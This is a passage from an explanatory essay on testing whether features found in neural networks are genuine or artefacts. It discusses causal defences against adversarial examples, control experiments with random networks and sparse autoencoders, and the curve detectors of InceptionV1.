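The derivative measures how quickly the network's output changes with the perturbation. The factor in front depends on how probable the perturbation is for that picture. It equals 1 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.9. Since this probability is unknown, they approximate it by the network's confidence in the wrong label. They then train networks to keep $\hat\theta$ small, and report large improvements in robustness for several network designs.

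The follow-up makes more sense as a causal study than the earlier one, because researchers add the perturbation from outside. The "causal parameter" is essentially a weighted measure of the network's sensitivity to small changes. It doesn't show what the features mean, and the follow-up doesn't use pictures of features to justify the method.

### Other causal accounts of adversarial examples

Several other researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Most agree that networks learn correlations that are not causal in the world and that attackers exploit them, but they disagree about what produces these correlations.

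*CausalAdv* (2021) attributes adversarial vulnerability to a spurious correlation between an image's label and its style. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) assumes a confounding pattern that affects both the image and the prediction, and tries to remove its influence with masks that imitate how the retina samples a scene. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests backgrounds, colours or camera angles as possible confounders, and uses an instrumental variable. For text classifiers, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes a confounder that an attacker can manipulate, making a correlation that helps on ordinary text harmful under attack.

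These accounts are plausible for shortcuts such as water behind a duck. It is less clear how they apply to faint noise, which changes neither the pond nor the camera angle. The noise would have to change the network's features for the pond or the angle without visibly changing either, and we would still need to explain why those features are so easy to change.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, object that a causal model built around particular attacks gives less protection against others, so they model ordinary pictures instead. They assume that one set of factors, $S$, determines the label and another, $Z$ (not an instrument here), affects only how the picture looks. For a horse, $S$ would include the shape of the eyes and ears, while $Z$ would include the colour of the coat and the background. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures from both, and part of the training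 objective penalises shared information between $S$ and $Z$. To classify an attacked picture, the method cleans it, then uses only $S$.

The first test used 2,000 artificial data points that follow this graph exactly. An ordinary classifier dropped to 0% accuracy at an attack strength of 1.2. At a strength of 6.4, a causal model that didn't separate the two sets of factors was still 61.4% accurate, and one that did was at least 71.8% accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling how the data arise, and a smaller part from separating causal factors from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the full method averaged 86.39% accuracy across attacks it had not trained on, about four percentage points more than the best earlier defence.

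A defence that works well is only weak evidence for the causal graph behind it. *Causal Information Bottleneck* takes its graph from outside knowledge because learning one from such high-dimensional data isn't feasible. *CausAdv* (2024), which reviews earlier causal defences, describes the role of spurious correlations as an assumption that several of them share. *CausalAdv* reports that the method derived from its graph resembles variants of adversarial training, which other researchers had already developed without a causal graph.

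## Tests that tell a genuine feature from an artefact

If a defence would have worked without the causal theory behind it, its success is weak evidence for the theory. Likewise, a result supports the claim that a beak feature is genuine only to the extent that an artefact would have been less likely than a genuine feature to produce that result.

### How much an observation counts

Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a unit responds to beaks and that the network uses it to recognise birds. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that it only appears to do so because of an artefact. After an observation $O$, Bayes' rule gives the odds

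$$\frac{P(G\mid O)}{P(A\mid O)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(O\mid A)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It can vary a lot, as two examples with invented numbers show:

| Observation | Probability if genuine | Probability if an artefact | Ratio if we observe it | Ratio if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computed picture of the unit shows a beak | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
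| A forecast of the unit's values on new photographs is correct | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 |

If we start from even odds, the picture raises the probability that the feature is genuine from 50% to 53%, and the forecast raises it to 89%. The picture is weak evidence because penalties and image generators often produce recognisable things even when the feature is an artefact. Failing to get a beak would be more informative, since it would halve the odds.

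Ten independent pictures would multiply the odds by $1.125^{10} \approx 3.2$. But if the same generator made all ten and tends to add beaks, the other nine provide almost no further evidence beyond the first.

Nobody knows the probability in the artefact column, but a control experiment estimates it by repeating the procedure in a case where the feature can't be genuine. Kim and colleagues' study of causal features lacked such a control. One example would have been an estimator that always returns zero.

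### Photographs that differ in one property

We could photograph the same duck twice from the same spot, once with its beak showing and once with its beak tucked into its back feathers. If the unit's value drops whenever the beak is hidden, the water can't be the cause, because it is in both photographs, and neither can an image generator, because we didn't use one.

Changing exactly one property of a real scene is hard, and we may not notice what else has changed. A duck that tucks in its beak, for example, also turns its head and bends its neck. We could instead hold a card in front of the beak in one photograph and in front of the tail in the other. Both pictures then contain the card, but it is something that ducks don't usually have next to them.

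### Specific effects and random changes

If the network uses a beak feature to recognise birds, removing the feature should make it worse at recognising birds but not buses. General damage to the layer would make it worse at both. Bau and colleagues found this kind of specific effect when they removed the 20 units most important for recognising "ski resort". A specific effect can still mislead us about what a unit detects, because removing a unit that detects ski lifts would affect recognition of ski resorts just as specifically as removing one that detects snow.

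Another control is a random change of the same size, like the random patches that Hesse and colleagues compared with their suppressing patches. It rules out the explanation that any change would have had the same effect.

Random changes inside a network are often too weak a baseline, because pushing in a random direction has almost no effect on later layers, and nearly any direction chosen for a reason will have more. A fairer comparison is to suppress another feature that is equally active on the same picture. In the earlier example, suppressing "blue feathers" changed the label from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this happens on 60% of blue jay photographs. If suppressing other equally active features produces the same label 2% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 30. If it does so 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2, and the test gives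 almost no support for the name "blue feathers".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a control of this kind to whole dictionaries of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of language models, and compared them with three versions that could learn less:

- One kept its dictionary directions at random values.
- Another could move each direction, but only while its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.
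- The last fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and learned only the thresholds and dictionary directions.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits change the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

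The last row is the most surprising because precise edits are supposed to be evidence that a feature means what its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

However, the version with partly movable directions is not fully random. Let $r$ be a random starting direction and $t$ a useful one, both of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so $0.8r + 0.6t$ also has a length of about 1. This combination satisfies the restriction, but its cosine similarity to $t$ is about 0.6. The directions can therefore move substantially towards useful ones, which makes this version's high scores weaker evidence against the tests than those of a dictionary that stays random.

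### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about beaks. If a method finds a "beak feature" in it that is as convincing as the one in a trained network, the result must come from the pictures, the network's design or the method. In earlier examples, Väth and colleagues produced counterfactual images for a random AlexNet that contained leopards added by a helper network, and Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to find algorithms in random networks.

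Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, crediting the idea to Adebayo and colleagues. They took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to identify, from that explanation, which words activated the feature.

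In the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. In another control, which replaced every word of the input with fresh random noise, they worked about as well as guessing. In small models, the explanations worked better for the trained networks than for the random ones.

A random network still passes on much of what is in its input. If a word is rare in the text, a feature that responds only to that word is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature, and found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained model but not in the random networks. We would expect this if the trained model's features were becoming more abstract. The control therefore shows that we can't tell from a high explanation score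 whether the trained model's features are artefacts, but it doesn't show that they are.

Something similar probably happens with pictures. An untrained image classifier passes on colours and edges, so it may well contain a unit we could reasonably name "orange". We would therefore learn little about what training had done by finding such a unit in a trained network. A unit that responds to beaks of every colour would be harder to explain this way.

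### Staying close to ordinary activity

An on-distribution check tests whether an altered picture or activity pattern resembles ordinary ones. For example, we can train a small classifier to tell them apart, as Geirhos and colleagues did with computed pictures and photographs. If the classifier succeeds, the network may be responding to how unusual the altered picture or pattern is.

The earlier example with two units showed that a very unusual pattern can be harmless, while a less unusual one can activate a pathway that ordinary pictures never use. It therefore helps to repeat the intervention in several ways, such as setting a feature to zero, to its average, and to its value on another photograph. If only zero changes the label, the change may come from the value zero itself rather than from losing the feature's information.

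### Other networks and new predictions

To interpret the result of triangulation, we need to know what varies between the networks. Suppose random starting weights produce an artefact in one in five networks. The chance that it also appears in four copies retrained from new random weights is $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. But if the artefact comes from the training photographs, like the lawns in the earlier dog pictures, all four copies will probably have it, because they learn from the same photographs.

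Crawford and colleagues used four retrained copies in this way to identify weaknesses specific to one network. Li and colleagues compared different training tasks, which can expose patterns that networks learn from only one task. But a feature that appears in only one network isn't necessarily an artefact, because one network may have learned to recognise birds by their beaks and another by their feet.

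Researchers can also mistake chance for a genuine feature if they test many units and report only the best one. If a meaningless unit has a 5% chance of passing some test for "beak", then about 26 of 512 meaningless units will pass. To avoid this mistake, researchers can write down the unit, the photographs and the expected change before they collect the results, or choose a unit on one set of photographs and test it on another.

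How informative a prediction fixed in advance can be depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the predicted result is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a unit might detect either birds or water. If most of the birds in the pictures are ducks on water, both explanations predict that the unit will be high on most pictures of birds. Predicting that it will be high on a robin in a tree and low on an empty pond would distinguish a bird feature from a water feature.

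### Planting the answer

In all these tests, nobody knows beforehand which features the network has. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to use a known cue, as Bender and colleagues did by making a classifier rely on background brightness. If a method misses the known cue, we shouldn't trust it to find unknown ones.

Korznikov and colleagues planted whole features in artificial activity patterns of 100 numbers, making each pattern by adding up about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number active, then counted how many of the original directions each autoencoder recovered with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

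When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3 out of 3,200. There are 32 times as many directions as dimensions, so many different sets of 20 directions can probably add up to nearly the same pattern. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right set. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features at a time, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

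In a more realistic version, some features were active in one pattern out of 16 and others in only one out of about 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other autoencoders recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. So an autoencoder's failure to find a feature for a rare bird is poor evidence that the network doesn't have one.

TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% also shows how planted cues can mislead. A method may do very well on a simple planted cue and much worse on the features of a real network, which are unlikely to be as simple.

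### Curve detectors

Curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the best-supported examples of a genuine feature. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten units in an early layer. They argue that each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and that together the ten cover nearly all orientations.

Computed pictures for these units always showed curves, even when the search had to produce several different pictures, but this isn't enough by itself. Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues tested this by drawing simple curves on a computer, and some of the drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

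A drawn arc has no numerals or hands, and none of the faint patterns that might accompany curves in photographs, so the unit can activate without a clock or those patterns. But these activation values are well outside the unit's usual range, so the experiment doesn't show what usually activates it.

To find out what usually activates the unit, Cammarata sorted over 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated it. He labelled them as matching curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, or pictures with no curve. The pictures that activated the unit strongly were nearly all curves. This is good evidence that strong activation indicates a curve, because he couldn't have been influenced by the unit's values when he chose the labels.

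The results were less clear for weak activations, which are much more common. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength and frequency, matching and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They think many of the other photographs contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. As evidence, they computed pictures of what the earlier units contributed, and these show curves. But some of those earlier units are curve detectors, so the computed pictures might show curves even if noise had activated the units. Asking new people to look for curves in the photographs would be a better test.

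Other experiments ruled out more general descriptions of the units:

- They turned photographs step by step. As the response of one unit faded, the response of the next one rose, which is what we would expect from a family of detectors for different orientations.
- They drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The response grew as the angles became rounder, so the units don't respond equally to every shape with the right orientation.
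- They changed the colour of the drawings and whether the shapes were filled in, and the units responded in much the same way.

They also found curve detectors in every vision network they examined in detail. A separate group reports in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* that many units in an image classifier respond to the curvature of outlines almost as selectively as some neurons in V4, a visual area of the primate brain.

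Finding a response in many networks doesn't show that it is useful. Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and they do so in many networks, including ones trained on scenes instead of objects. This response may be useful, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. It may also be a side effect of how networks build curve detectors, in which case all networks that build them the same way would have it.

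### Replacing the units with hand-written ones

The most ambitious test was to rebuild InceptionV1's curve-detecting units from scratch. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 combines edges and lines into curves. The hand-set units responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations.

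The blog post *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* reports a test of hand-written curve units in InceptionV1. Setting the original curve units to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the hand-written ones recovered about half of the loss. This is a much stricter test than naming the units, because the replacements have to supply values that later layers can use on real photographs. According to the post, Olah also avoided looking at the original network while he first wrote the replacements, so he couldn't copy its weights.

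The blogger was enthusiastic about the experiment but had several reservations. The sample was small enough that the improvement could be noise. For example, if the 3.3% refers to percentage points, the replacement recovered about 1.65. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.4 points. (The actual sample size may have been different, and comparing both versions on the same pictures reduces the error.)

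Setting all the curve units to zero may be unusually harmful. Zero is normal for unit 379 alone, which is zero in 89% of cases, but a picture of a wheel contains curves of every orientation, so later layers probably never receive zeros from all the curve units at once for such a picture. If much of the 3.3% comes from this unusual combination, a crude substitute with roughly normal values might also recover half of it.

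We could test this by replacing the curve units with units that are active just as often and as strongly, but at random positions. If the replacements recover none of the loss, the hand-written weights must work because of the information about curves. If they also recover half the loss, we learn very little from the experiment about whether the researchers understood the units.

A replacement that restored all the lost accuracy would be more convincing. The blogger thought this was achievable, partly because the hand-written version worked only in greyscale, which left an obvious way to improve it.

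### How many curve features are there?

The ten units leave gaps between some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve features in these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses an autoencoder whose features come in blocks of several directions. A single block covered all the orientations that were spread across the units and the ordinary autoencoder features.

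This makes it less clear whether there are ten curve features, several dozen, or one that can point in any direction, though it doesn't weaken the evidence that the network detects curves. A test can support the claim that a unit responds to curves without showing that the unit is the natural way to divide up what the network computes.

### What adversarial sensitivity leaves unsettled

Cammarata and colleagues call the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust". Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve could change a unit's value by several standard deviations. The researchers expect an attacker who can change every pixel would find worse cases.

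The units may still detect curves despite this fragility. As with neuron 147, a response to noise could be an error, in this case a false detection of a curve, or a correct response to a fine pattern that drawn and photographed curves also contain.

We could test this by computing noise that activates the original units and showing it to the hand-written ones, whose weights contain only the edges and lines that the researchers put there. If the hand-written units also respond, adding up many small edge signals is probably enough to make a curve detector fragile, and we can reasonably call the response a mistake about curves. If they don't, the original units may use something that the researchers left out. This could be a faint pattern or simply colour, so we would have to compare the two sets of units on greyscale pictures.

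### Which tests expose which artefacts

The table shows which tests can expose artefacts from each of four sources: the dataset, the network's own processing, the search for a change, and the tool that produces a picture or description for people. "Yes" means that the test can expose such an artefact, not that it always will. No single test covers every source well outside an artificial setting, but the tests have different weaknesses, so they can be combined. For example, photographs that differ in one property can be used together with a comparison of several network designs.

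| Test | Dataset | Network's processing | Search for a change | Picture or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs that differ in one property | Yes | No | Yes, because there is no search | Yes, because there is no generator |
| Random changes of equal size | No | No | Partly: shows whether any change would do | Yes, if random features get names too |
| Networks with random weights | Partly: patterns that need no learning | Partly: effects of the design | Yes | Yes |
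| On-distribution checks | No | Partly: unusual pathways | Yes | Yes, if the picture is unnatural |
| Specificity of the effect | Partly: separates a cue from its companions | Partly: overlap between features | No | Yes, if the name predicts the wrong effect |
| Replication in other networks | Only with different photographs | Only with different seeds, designs or tasks | Only with a different search | Only with a different tool |
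| Predictions fixed in advance | Only on photographs from elsewhere | No | Partly: prevents picking the best result | Yes |
| Planted, known cues | Yes, for the planted cue | Partly: real networks may differ | Yes, for the planted cue | Yes, for the planted cue |
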